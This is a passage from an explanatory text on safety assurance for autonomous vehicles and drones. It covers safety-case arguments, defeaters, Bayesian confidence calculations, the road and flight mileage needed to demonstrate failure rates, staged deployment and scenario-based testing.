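Much of the rest had no support yet. The fragment addressed 2 of the 14 component failures in the hazard analysis and 1 of the 6 high-level safety requirements, and 63 of its claims were unfinished. The team had not yet justified all the numerical settings in the code that came from outside sources. They had chosen to demonstrate a complete path through the argument rather than finish all of it.

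Denney and colleagues also showed how much a measure of completeness depends on what it counts. Their formula for "coverage of hazards" gave 74%, because they had fully developed 151 of the 204 claims about the hazards they had included. As a share of all 14 hazards, coverage was 14%. The finished claims were unevenly spread, with 149 about failures of the avionics and only 2 about failures of the actuators that move the control surfaces.

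Swift was also an easier case than the van, because its aileron control was conventional code with a full specification, and a pedestrian detector has no such specification.

### Confirmation bias and tidy diagrams

The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them set out to show that a system is safe. An engineer who has to support the claim "the van detects people as soon as they become visible" will look for successful tests, and may never open the file of complaints from cyclists. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) notes that it has contributed to severe accidents. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review later criticised the aircraft's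 safety case, and found that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for decades.

A neat diagram can make the problem worse, because GSN uses the same circle for a report on five tests and a report on 50,000. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, point out that the notation covers the structure of an argument but gives little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough. They add that engineers sometimes draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made. By then, acting on a weakness in the argument is expensive.

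People can also select favourable evidence in prose, so the notation did not create these problems. A diagram at least shows an assessor where to look, although it leaves out any claim that nobody thought of making.

### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

One remedy is to make the search for weaknesses part of the safety case. A *defeater* is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the opposite of a claim, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. Logs of the van passing parked cars at 9 metres per second on one street would rebut the claim that it always slows down. Using only adult-height dummies in the detection tests would undercut the detection claim, because the tests don't show whether the van detects children.

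The developer can answer the problem with the dummies by testing child-sized ones, by keeping the van away from schools, or by openly accepting the doubt as part of the residual risk. Until then, under the rules that *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes, the detection claim and every claim above it, including the top one, are unsupported. The rules are deliberately harsh, to prevent a team from offsetting a serious gap in one place with many test reports in another.

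These rules belong to Assurance 2.0, a framework that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed. Their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), ties confidence to the number and severity of the defeaters that the developer has considered and dealt with. The framework also restricts the reasoning to five kinds of step:

- **Concretion** makes a vague claim precise, for example by replacing "safe" with a crash rate.
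- **Substitution** replaces a claim with an equivalent one, such as a claim about dummies for a claim about people.
- **Decomposition** divides a claim into parts.
- **Calculation** derives one value from others, as with the limit of 1 missed person in 10,000.
- **Evidence incorporation** attaches a test result or other record to a claim.

Each step in the argument needs a *side claim* that explains why the step is valid. When the developer substitutes dummies for people in tests, the side claim is that the network responds to both in the same way. An ordinary diagram could easily omit this claim, even though the dummy tests are evidence about people only if it is true.

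Assurance 2.0 aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would overturn the conclusion. This standard is very demanding for a vehicle on public roads. In the earlier example, about 2% of the van's unusual events were still new types after 100,000 miles. Its developer should therefore expect new information, and could at most argue that it would be unlikely to change the decision.

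Which defeaters are found also depends on who looks for them. A team that wants approval can list twenty easy objections and answer them all. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops at which outside specialists looked for defeaters in their templates, which is better protection against this than asking a team to doubt its own work. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) also recommends counter-cases, in which somebody argues that the claim is false.

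### Putting numbers on confidence

A safety case has to lead to a yes or a no even when some doubt remains, so several researchers have tried to calculate how much confidence the top claim deserves. Suppose experts are 95% confident in each of the van's four claims, and the top claim follows if all four are true. If the doubts are independent, confidence in the top claim is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. But the doubts may share a cause, such as a faulty speed sensor that affects several tests. Without assuming independence, the developer can say only that confidence in the top claim is between 80%, if no two claims can be false together, and 95%, if the four claims can only be false together.

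In this example, the experts' choice of 95% for each claim affects the result more than the independence assumption does. If they had chosen 90%, the result under independence would have been 66%. The calculation also assumes that the four claims are sufficient. If they are not, the mistake is of the kind most likely to stay hidden in a safety case.

Denney and colleagues tried a more elaborate method on one claim about Swift, that its autopilot correctly calculates the angle at which the wing meets the air. The evidence was wind-tunnel calibration, a review of the formula, a proof about the code and the sensor's published failure rate. They represented the doubts in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, and obtained a confidence of about 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they classed as "high". But confidence in the proof came mainly from the judgement of the people who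 had developed the verification tools. The team also acknowledged that they needed to better justify the weight given to each source of doubt.

Other methods calculate belief, disbelief and uncertainty separately, so that a lack of evidence gives a different result from evenly balanced evidence. A simpler method reports the fraction of defeaters the developer has resolved, such as 18 out of 20. This is easy to understand, but the fraction improves whenever somebody adds a trivial defeater and resolves it.

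Graydon and Holloway tested whether such methods give dependable results. Diemert and colleagues report that the pair had minimal success reproducing the worked examples in the original publications and found some of the results implausible. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods need further validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service. *Automating Semantic Analysis* likewise argues that no single measurement can capture confidence. The numbers can still help a developer see which doubt has the most effect, but an assessor shouldn't approve the van on the basis of a calculated figure of 81%.

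Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases, a category that includes safety cases. The most common ways of assessing confidence were review by colleagues, defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) and comparison with checklists. The participants preferred methods without numbers and had concerns about the numerical ones. They also mentioned the extra work, poor guidance and results that depend on who interprets them. The researchers recruited through their own professional networks, so the sample may over-represent people who already believe in assurance cases.

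These interviews are evidence about how engineers work, but they can't establish whether safety cases lead to better decisions. To test that directly, researchers could give two groups of assessors the same evidence about several vehicles, some with serious hidden flaws, and give only one group a structured argument as well. If that group rejected more of the flawed vehicles without rejecting more of the sound ones, the structure would have helped.

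### When one model does the driving

The four claims about the van separate detecting a person from deciding how to drive. *Argus* (2025) describes end-to-end driving systems as combining perception, prediction and planning in a single model. The model receives camera images, radar data, route points and the vehicle's speed and position, and produces a short planned path with a target speed. A separate controller converts these into steering, throttle and brake commands.

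If the van used such a model, engineers might have no list of detected pedestrians to check, so they couldn't apply the limit of 1 missed person in 10,000. Some end-to-end models produce intermediate results, such as a map of occupied space, but a correct map doesn't prove that the model used it to choose a path. The developer would have to merge the claims about slowing and detection into one claim about behaviour, "the van slows beside parked vehicles and brakes for anyone who steps out", and support it with tests of the whole vehicle.

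A single model that both detects people and plans the route can require far more testing than separate modules. Suppose detection depends on 50 combinations of clothing, posture and light, and planning depends on 40 road layouts. With separate modules, engineers could test 50 conditions for detection and 40 for planning, or 90 in total. In a single model, any appearance might interact with any layout, which gives 50 × 40 = 2,000 combinations. Engineers can rely on the separate tests only if the planner receives nothing except the detector's output, and if they have tested how the planner responds to the detector's mistakes.

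Published evidence about end-to-end systems is still far from meeting this need. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that it consists mostly of benchmark scores rather than safety guarantees. *Argus* cites studies of such systems in which violations occurred even in scenarios used in training, so a developer can't treat those scenarios as proven safe.

Chen and colleagues, one of whom works at the British self-driving company Wayve, responded by dividing up the development process instead of the model. They split it into requirements, testing and operation after release, and examined each activity under six headings from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. This should make topics harder to overlook, but much of the resulting evidence will concern how carefully people worked rather than how the van behaves.

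Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover what large AI models can do only after training, and that many applications depend on models that another company maintains and may change without notice. A safety case for a van that uses such a model would therefore need a claim that the installed version is the one the van's developer tested.

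*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) considers vision-language-action models, which take instructions in words as well as camera images and can explain their driving in text. Accepting instructions creates a new hazard, because a passenger might tell the car to reverse when somebody is behind it. The paper proposes two reusable GSN patterns, one for arguing that the system rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts safe ones. The second is needed because a system that rejected every instruction would still satisfy the first. Both patterns divide the claim by driving situation, because whether an instruction such as "turn left" is safe can depend on the junction.

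They applied the patterns to SimLingo, a research model that drives using a camera. They listed nine situations, including changing lanes, overtaking and reversing, and worked out what could happen in each if the system obeyed a dangerous instruction. They also extended the usual hazard analysis to record the expected results of safe instructions.

The safety case's top claim is that SimLingo is "sufficiently safe to use", but only in CARLA, a driving simulator. One stated reason for accepting safe instructions is to avoid penalty points, which affect the simulator score, not passenger safety. The procedure for writing the case is also open to the confirmation-bias criticism, because it creates the claims and then searches the system's documents for evidence to support each one, with no explicit step for finding evidence against them.

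Yu and colleagues plan to add patterns for ambiguous or hostile instructions, uncertainty and inconsistent inputs. Even with these patterns, an argument that a model rejects dangerous instructions could cover only dangers its sensors can detect. It would not cover the earlier example of the child crouching out of the camera's view.

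## Calculating what road and flight testing can prove

The most direct evidence that a vehicle rarely crashes is a long record of operation without a crash. *Mile-based testing* estimates a vehicle's failure rate from the distance or hours it operates in naturally occurring conditions. It suits learned components because nobody has to specify what a pedestrian looks like or interpret a network's weights. The difficulty is the distance required, which the van's developer can calculate before the first test drive.

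### How far the van must drive

Suppose the van has r serious-injury crashes per mile on average, and what happens in one mile doesn't affect any other. Its chance of driving n miles without such a crash is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−rn) when r is small. The developer wants the test to be long enough that a van that missed its target would probably crash during it. For a confidence level C, the chance that such a van gets through without a crash must be no more than 1 − C. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives the length of the test:

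n = −ln(1 − C) / r

To show with 95% confidence that it meets its target of one crash per 10 million miles, the van must drive about 30 million miles without a crash, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. A fleet of 50 vans, each driving 80 miles a day for 300 days a year, would need 25 years. The separate limit for people who step out from behind parked vehicles is one serious injury per 100 million miles, which would take the same fleet 250 years to test.

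If the van crashes once during the test, it may still meet its target, but the developer needs more miles to show that. The chance of having at most one crash is e^(−rn) × (1 + rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 4.74. A test that allows one crash therefore takes about 47 million miles.

The word "confidence" is easy to misread here. A successful test doesn't mean that the van has a 95% probability of meeting its target. It means that a van that missed the target would have had at most a 5% chance of doing so well. The test can also fail good vans:

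| Van's true crash rate | Chance of no crash in 30 million miles | Chance of at most one crash in 47 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million miles | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 20 million miles | 22% | 31% |
| 1 in 100 million miles | 74% | 92% |

A van twice as safe as the target would usually fail either test. A good van is more likely to pass the longer test, but the developer must choose between the tests in advance. Planning to stop at 30 million miles if there is no crash, and to continue to 47 million if there is one, gives a borderline van two chances and raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

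### Hundreds of millions of miles

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to deaths. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles per hour (Strigini, 2021).

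Showing an improvement takes much longer because the two rates being compared are similar. Kalra and Paddock calculated that demonstrating a fatality rate 20% below that of human drivers would take about 5 billion miles. Even with that improvement, about 43 people would probably die over that distance. Measuring a rate near the human level to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

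In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) called the 400-year figure "just silly", because 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. His arithmetic is right, but a fleet that size is already a mass deployment, so the public would be sharing the road with it before anyone knew the result. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) accepts that gauging safety accurately could be impossible until very many autonomous vehicles are on the roads.

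Jones also argued that driverless cars avoid drunk driving and that human drivers cause many of the crashes involving driverless cars. Both are reasons to expect a lower crash rate, which would improve a car's chance of passing the test, but they don't shorten the test for a given target.

Counting events more common than serious injuries, such as minor collisions, would shorten the test. If the target for minor collisions were one per 100,000 miles, 50 vans could complete the test in three months. But the developer would then need to know how many minor collisions the van has for each serious one. The ratio for human drivers may be wrong for a van that stops reliably for cars but occasionally fails to see a pedestrian. Disengagements, when a safety driver takes over, have a similar problem. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*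 that a falling trend in disengagements is useful for planning a test programme but unsuitable as the basis for a safety claim.

### One failure per billion flight hours

The same formula works for aircraft, with hours in place of miles. Suppose a developer can keep 20 drones in the air for 2,000 hours a year each:

| Target | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time for 20 drones |
|---|---|---|
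| 1 failure per 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 9 months |
| 1 failure per million hours | 3 million | 75 years |
| 1 failure per billion hours | 3 billion | 75,000 years |

Flight testing alone could support the first target, which might suit a small drone over empty farmland. It could not support the target in the last row, which is aviation's usual limit for catastrophic failures.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or one failure per 10 billion hours. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average. A test that could dependably distinguish this system from one ten times worse would need three failures and take 342 years.

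They then examined two ways of avoiding such long tests. One was to fix each bug as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, removing six bugs from a program had reduced its failure probability from 0.98 per input to less than 0.001. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability. Common bugs appear early and the remaining ones take longer to find, so finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

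The other way was to have separate teams write several versions of the software and to take a vote among the versions' outputs. If each version fails once per 100,000 hours and they fail independently, a given pair should fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if shared mistakes make the pair fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably reveal no joint failure, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

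### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should expect next from a system that has never failed. They used Bayesian inference, which starts with a *prior*, a description of how likely each possible failure rate seemed before the test, and updates it with the results. For an observer who begins with no particular opinion about the rate, the chance of a further period t without failure, after a period t₀ without failure, is:

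t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The system therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. If the van has driven 30 million miles without a serious-injury crash, its chance of driving another 10 million without one is 30/40, or 75%. The chance falls to 50% for another 30 million miles and 9% for another 300 million.

Other ways of describing ignorance change these percentages, but Littlewood and Strigini show that none of them lets a test support a claim about a period several orders of magnitude longer than the test itself. To conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, someone must have believed something very close to that before the test. Most of the confidence in an ultra-reliable system therefore has to come from evidence other than such tests.

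Repairing a fault can introduce a worse one. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that the only way to be confident in a repair seems to be another long run without failure. Retraining the van's network after it fails to detect a cyclist is such a repair, and it may change how the network responds to everyone else.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor should be careful about how to express prior belief. A full prior assigns a probability to every possible crash rate, and nobody has enough evidence to do that. An assessor who fills the gaps with a convenient mathematical curve adds assumptions without meaning to, and those assumptions can determine the answer when the data contain few or no crashes.

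In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor specifies only the prior beliefs they can defend, then calculates the result for the least favourable prior consistent with them. Zhao and colleagues extended the method to autonomous vehicles, including cases where the record contains some failures.

Suppose the van's assessor is 90% sure before road testing that its rate is below 1 in 100 million miles, ten times better than the target. The assessor has no opinion about how the remaining 10% is distributed. The least favourable prior then contains only two possibilities:

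- With 90% probability, the rate is exactly 1 in 100 million miles. A lower rate would make a crash-free record more likely and so help the van's case.
- With 10% probability, the rate is just above 1 in 10 million miles, so the van narrowly misses its target. A much worse van would almost certainly crash during a long test, and a clean record would rule it out. The narrow miss is the hardest to detect.

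After 8.3 million crash-free miles, the assessor multiplies each probability by the chance of such a record. The first gives 0.9 × e^(−0.083) = 0.828, and the second gives 0.1 × e^(−0.83) = 0.044. The confidence that the van meets its target is 0.828 / (0.828 + 0.044), or 95%. The distance is little more than a quarter of the 30 million miles in the classical test, but it varies greatly with the prior belief:

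| Prior confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100 million miles | Crash-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33 million |
| 80% | 17 million |
| 90% | 8.3 million |
| 95% | None |

If the assessor is 50% sure beforehand that the van meets the stricter rate, the van needs more test miles than in the classical test. At 95%, it needs none, because the assessor must already be at least 95% sure that it meets the target. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for fatalities. The classical test required 275 million miles, while theirs required 69 million with a 90% prior belief that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million with a 10% belief.

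In this example, no amount of crash-free driving can support a claim stricter than one crash per 100 million miles, because the prior belief gives no reason to expect a lower rate. The least favourable prior also depends on the question. The prior that is least favourable for judging whether the van meets its target may give too optimistic a prediction of the average crash rate.

One crash is enough to remove the advantage. Suppose the assessor is certain that no van can do better than one serious-injury crash in a billion miles, since other drivers will sometimes hit it. With the same 90% belief, one crash raises the distance required from 8.3 million to 54 million miles, more than the 47 million in the classical test. Under the least favourable prior, a good van would now hardly ever crash, so the crash is strong evidence that this van isn't a good one. If the best conceivable rate were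 one in a million billion miles, the figure Zhao and colleagues use for fatalities, the distance would be 192 million miles.

### What could justify 90%?

The method's benefit depends on whether the assessor can defend the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest supporting it with failure-free simulation, verification of simple safety functions that don't use machine learning, and the history of similar systems.

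The value of a developer's past record is the easiest to calculate. Littlewood and Strigini showed that if a development method has succeeded on all n previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90%, the developer would need eight earlier vans, all similar to the new one and all with crash rates below 1 in 100 million miles. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence takes about 300 million crash-free miles for each van, or 2.4 billion in total, so a new industry can't have such a record.

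Simple safety functions are a better but limited source. Engineers could perhaps become 90% sure that the code for the 15-metre braking rule contains no faults. But the rule protects only people the sensors detect, and the van's target includes every serious-injury crash, whoever is at fault.

For the van, the 90% looks hard to defend. Waymo's overall human benchmark is 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. If the van still had one in twenty of those crashes because it could not avoid them, for example when a speeding car hits it from behind, its rate would be 0.0105 per million miles, which is worse than 1 in 100 million. A slow van in a quiet town may face less danger than those drivers, but the developer would have to show that.

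If the assessor held a more modest belief, such as 90% confidence that the rate was below 1 in 20 million miles, the van would still need only 15 million crash-free miles, half the classical distance. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) recommends formal methods for questioning experts and recording their reasons. These methods make the judgement easier to inspect, although no prior is objectively correct. If experts could reasonably choose either 85% or 95%, the assessor should calculate the required distance for both. In the original example, 85% confidence requires 13 million miles and 95% requires none.

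### Earning confidence in stages

Even 8.3 million miles would take 50 vans about seven years, so a developer may want to begin service with less evidence. Developers commonly start small and expand while nothing goes wrong, often relying on intuition. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how much future operation the record so far can support. An earlier version, *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2021), describes the result as "more moderate, but useful, confidence".

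The van shows why the size of each stage matters. With the 90% belief from the first example, the least favourable prior gives these chances of at least one serious-injury crash:

| Next stage | With no driving record | After 1 million crash-free miles |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 miles | 10.1% | 0.5% |
| 1 million miles | 10.9% | 3.6% |
| 10 million miles | 18.6% | 16% |

A million miles without a crash greatly lowers the crash risk that could remain over the next 100,000 miles, but barely lowers it over the next 10 million. Such a record therefore falls far short of supporting a sudden tenfold expansion, but a developer could add a few vans at a time and recalculate the risk after each stage.

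In the table's worst case, almost all the danger comes at the start, when a hidden defect could injure somebody on the first day. A safety driver would reduce that danger, but the miles would then be weaker evidence of how safe the van is without one. The early danger is also an ethical problem because it falls on the residents of the first town, who haven't agreed to take part, while later towns benefit from what the developer learns. If ten developers each started with well-founded 90% confidence in their vans, about one would be wrong, and its van might be far worse than expected.

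*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes the dilemma as circular because only deployment can resolve the uncertainty, but the uncertainty is a reason not to deploy. It proposes basing the decision on validation, engineering rigour, feedback after deployment and safety culture together. RAND adds that deploying early may help cars improve faster and save more lives overall, but warns that a crash by an immature vehicle could cause a backlash that stops the industry. A regulator cannot determine from either consideration how much risk the first town to host the cars should accept.

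A developer can look for mistakes in the safety case before anyone gets hurt by checking its assumptions against what happens on the road. The van's argument assumed that somebody steps out in front of it once every 1,000 miles, so a stage of 100,000 miles should produce about 100 such events. If it produces 300, the calculation behind the permitted number of missed pedestrians is wrong, and the developer should stop expanding even if the van braked in time every time.

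### What the logs leave out

All these calculations need a count of failures, but the count may leave out important details. Salako and Muhammad studied a monitor that checks each planned movement of a vehicle and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when a plan is safe (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous plan. Some logs record only that a failure occurred, not which kind it was.

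In one example, the assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the monitor makes fewer than about one error in 9 billion decisions. As long as there are no failures, an assessor with a detailed log and one with a coarse log need the same number of correct decisions. If the first failure comes after about 900 billion correct decisions, the assessor with the detailed log, who knows the type of failure, needs about 10 trillion more to return to 95% confidence. The assessor with the coarse log, who doesn't know the type, needs only about 10 billion more. At ten decisions a second, one vehicle would have to operate continuously for roughly 32,000 years in the first case and 32 years in the second.

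The assessor with less information reaches the more optimistic conclusion, even though both assessors use the least favourable prior. A good monitor may produce occasional false alarms but almost never allow a dangerous plan. It is therefore very hard to believe the monitor is good if the log records that it allowed a dangerous plan, whereas an assessor whose log records only "failure" can still attribute it to a false alarm. If the prior evidence can't exclude a monitor that never makes one of the two errors, a single failure reduces confidence to zero in the detailed calculation, and no amount of further success restores it.

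For coarse logs, Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every combination of failure types consistent with the log and using the lowest result. Two failures give three combinations. Better logs are preferable, but it can be hard to decide what type a failure was. If the monitor makes the van brake, engineers have to reconstruct the event in simulation to find out whether the van would have hit someone under its original plan.

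The numbers illustrate the effect and are not estimates for a real vehicle. The tested claim also concerns the total error rate, which counts a needless stop and a missed pedestrian equally. A safety case for the van would need a separate limit for each.

### When the assumptions fail

**A representative sample.** *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) compares mile-based testing with drawing situations at random from the operational profile. Real test programmes often do too much of their driving in easy places. The van in an earlier example had 0.05 serious-injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 0.55 in the town centre, and drove a tenth of its miles in the centre. Suppose only 3% of the test miles are there. The average rate in the test is then 0.97 × 0.05 + 0.03 × 0.55 = 0.065 per million miles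 instead of 0.10. The chance of completing 30 million miles without a serious-injury crash rises from 5% to 14%, although the van is no safer.

A vision system's failure rate changes with the conditions, and it is more likely to fail in heavy rain than in clear weather. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) therefore divides the operational design domain into situations and estimates a component's reliability in each. Three conditions with two values each, such as rain or no rain, give eight situations. Dividing the domain this way shows where evidence is missing, but it leaves less evidence for each situation. The developer would need 240 million miles to demonstrate the van's target separately in all eight with the classical test.

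Test miles may not be independent. Fifty vans in the same fog may all fail for the same reason, and a long dry summer may produce millions of miles that are all easy in the same way. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which a failure can change the chance that the next test also fails. Salako and Muhammad applied a similar model to their monitor and found that if the assessor has any doubt about independence, a growing record of success at first raises the worst-case confidence but eventually lowers it towards zero. A very long run without failure could also be the result of conditions that stayed easy throughout.

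**An unchanged environment.** Suppose the van has driven its 8.3 million crash-free miles and the developer wants to expand to a second town. The assessor is 95% sure that the van will be no more dangerous there. Under Zhao and colleagues' 2020 method, the van needs another 9.1 million crash-free miles in the second town, more than it needed in the first. If the assessor were completely sure, the van would need none. The 5% doubt adds so many miles because driving in the first town does nothing to resolve it.

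Evidence from one setting can still have some value in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example based on test scenarios rather than miles, in which 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old domain replace about 120 in the new one.

The calculation assumes an unchanged vehicle, so strictly the mileage count starts again whenever the software changes. If the developer updates the van every month, 50 vans drive only 100,000 miles with each version. A crash-free month then supports a crash rate of about 1 in 33,000 miles, 300 times the target.

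### The dispute over stating probabilities

Some engineers think the calculations do more harm than good, since the assumptions are never exactly true. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) describe practitioners they respect who consider it infeasible to state probabilities for design faults, and who regard the demand for such figures as a waste of resources and "a dangerous temptation for self-delusion". These practitioners want better methods of assurance, without numbers. Others defend existing practice on the same grounds, arguing that if nobody can demonstrate one failure per billion hours, aviation is right to certify software without such a demonstration.

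Littlewood and Strigini reply that these two groups disagree about which practices will make accidents rare enough, and that this is a question about probability. Refusing to state a figure doesn't remove the uncertainty. An assessor who approves the van has still judged that it is unlikely to injure people too often, but without a figure nobody else can examine that judgement. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, likewise expect expert judgement to remain part of safety arguments, because safety claims are rarely certain.

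The critics are right that putting a number on a guess can make it seem better founded than it is. In the van's case, raising the prior belief from 90% to 95% removes the need for any road test. The calculations are more trustworthy when they show that a claim has too little support. If a developer cites a million crash-free miles as proof that the van meets its target, the basic formula shows that the record alone supports a rate of only about one crash in 330,000 miles. In the mailing-list exchange with Jones, Strigini accepted that it is normally wrong to assume the system and its environment don't change. He defended the calculation as a best-case check, since a claim that fails even under ideal conditions is certainly too optimistic.

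Herd and colleagues report that industry usually argues numerically for selected components and qualitatively for the rest. They consider complete statistical evidence for a whole system infeasible. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, shows that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, but that doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. Ashmore therefore doubts that standards will require it, and warns that developers who only follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

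The reliability that engineers can demonstrate for software depends on the system and the available evidence, and they can demonstrate higher reliability if they plan for testing and proof while designing the system. Littlewood and Strigini also reject a common reading of their work, that engineers can never justify claiming a software failure rate below one in 10,000 or 100,000 demands.

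## Using scenarios and simulation as evidence

Fifty vans would need 25 years to drive 30 million miles, and most of those miles would be uneventful. *Scenario-based testing* saves time by putting the vehicle into chosen situations, usually difficult ones, in simulation, on a track or on the road. In one day, a simulator could produce more pedestrians stepping out from behind parked vehicles than a real van would meet in its working life. But passing these scenarios doesn't show how often the van would crash in the town, and simulated results are useful only if the real van would behave the same way.

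### From a description to a test

In their 2025 paper on scenario-based testing, Zhao and colleagues list four levels of scenario, from a plain-language description to a test that a computer can run:

| Level | What it contains | Example for the van |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A description in ordinary language | A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle |
| Abstract | The same description in a fixed vocabulary that software can read | Road: residential street. Obstacle: parked vehicle. Actor: pedestrian, hidden, enters the van's lane |
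| Logical | A range for each quantity | Van's speed 5–10 metres per second, distance 5–30 metres, walking speed 0.5–3 metres per second, rain 0–2.5 millimetres per hour |
| Concrete | One value for each quantity | 7.5 metres per second, 10 metres, 1.4 metres per second, 1 millimetre per hour |

Only concrete scenarios can be run as tests. Trying 20 values for each of the four quantities in the logical scenario would turn one sentence of description into 20⁴ = 160,000 concrete scenarios.

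Developers can draw scenarios from several sources, including crash records, which show what has already hurt people. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, chose 14 driving skills to test, such as turning left across traffic. The skills cover the crash types that made up 63.3% of crashes reported in one Michigan county in 2021. However, crash records mostly reflect human drivers' mistakes.

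Driving logs record how people normally behave. Liu and colleagues extracted 11,701 cases of one vehicle cutting in front of another from a public dataset and used them to work out which combinations of distance and speed are realistic. But logs contain few dangerous cases. Experts can add some through hazard analysis, as the van's developer did with the pedestrian behind the parked vehicle, but they can add only the cases they think of.

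Scenarios can also come from automated search, in which a program varies a scenario, runs each version in a simulator, keeps those that came closest to failure and varies them again. In *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics*, Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026) studied more than 32,000 simulated roads that search programs had designed to make a lane-keeping system leave its lane. A search can find surprising cases, but only within the limits people set for it. These roads include no junctions or roundabouts because they came from a software competition with simple rules for what counted as a road.

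Those limits often exclude other automated vehicles. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated car that avoids a scripted vehicle. When a second automated car replaces the scripted vehicle, with the same start and destination, the two collide because each keeps reacting to the other. Fifty vans leaving one depot would meet each other every morning, so their developer should include scenarios in which they interact.

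### The probability of failure per scenario

Zhao and colleagues propose measuring safety as the *probability of failure per scenario*: the chance that the vehicle fails in a concrete scenario drawn at random from the operational profile. If the domain consists of several logical scenarios, the overall probability is a weighted sum:

probability of failure per scenario = (share of scenario 1 × failure probability in scenario 1) + (share of scenario 2 × failure probability in scenario 2) + …

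If the van meets ten scenarios per mile and a failure means a serious-injury crash, the target of one crash per 10 million miles equals one failure per 100 million scenarios.

*Coverage* is the proportion of the identified scenarios, or of the ranges within them, that the tests have included. It's a popular measure of progress, but it contains neither of the quantities in the sum. Imagine that the developer divides the domain into 1,000 logical scenarios and runs 100 concrete tests of each. Two versions of the van have one fault each, which causes a failure in 1% of the cases in one logical scenario:

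| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Where the fault appears | Pulling away from the kerb as a cyclist passes | Meeting a horse in a narrow street |
| Share of real scenarios | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Coverage | 100% | 100% |
| Failures expected in the tests | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of failure per scenario | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |

Version A is a thousand times worse than the target and version B is ten times better, but their test reports would look alike.

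The coverage figure also depends on how engineers divide continuous quantities such as speed into bands. Five tests, each in a different speed band, cover 100% of the bands if there are five and 10% if there are fifty. If the van passes all 100 tests in one logical scenario, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails in fewer than about 3% of such cases.

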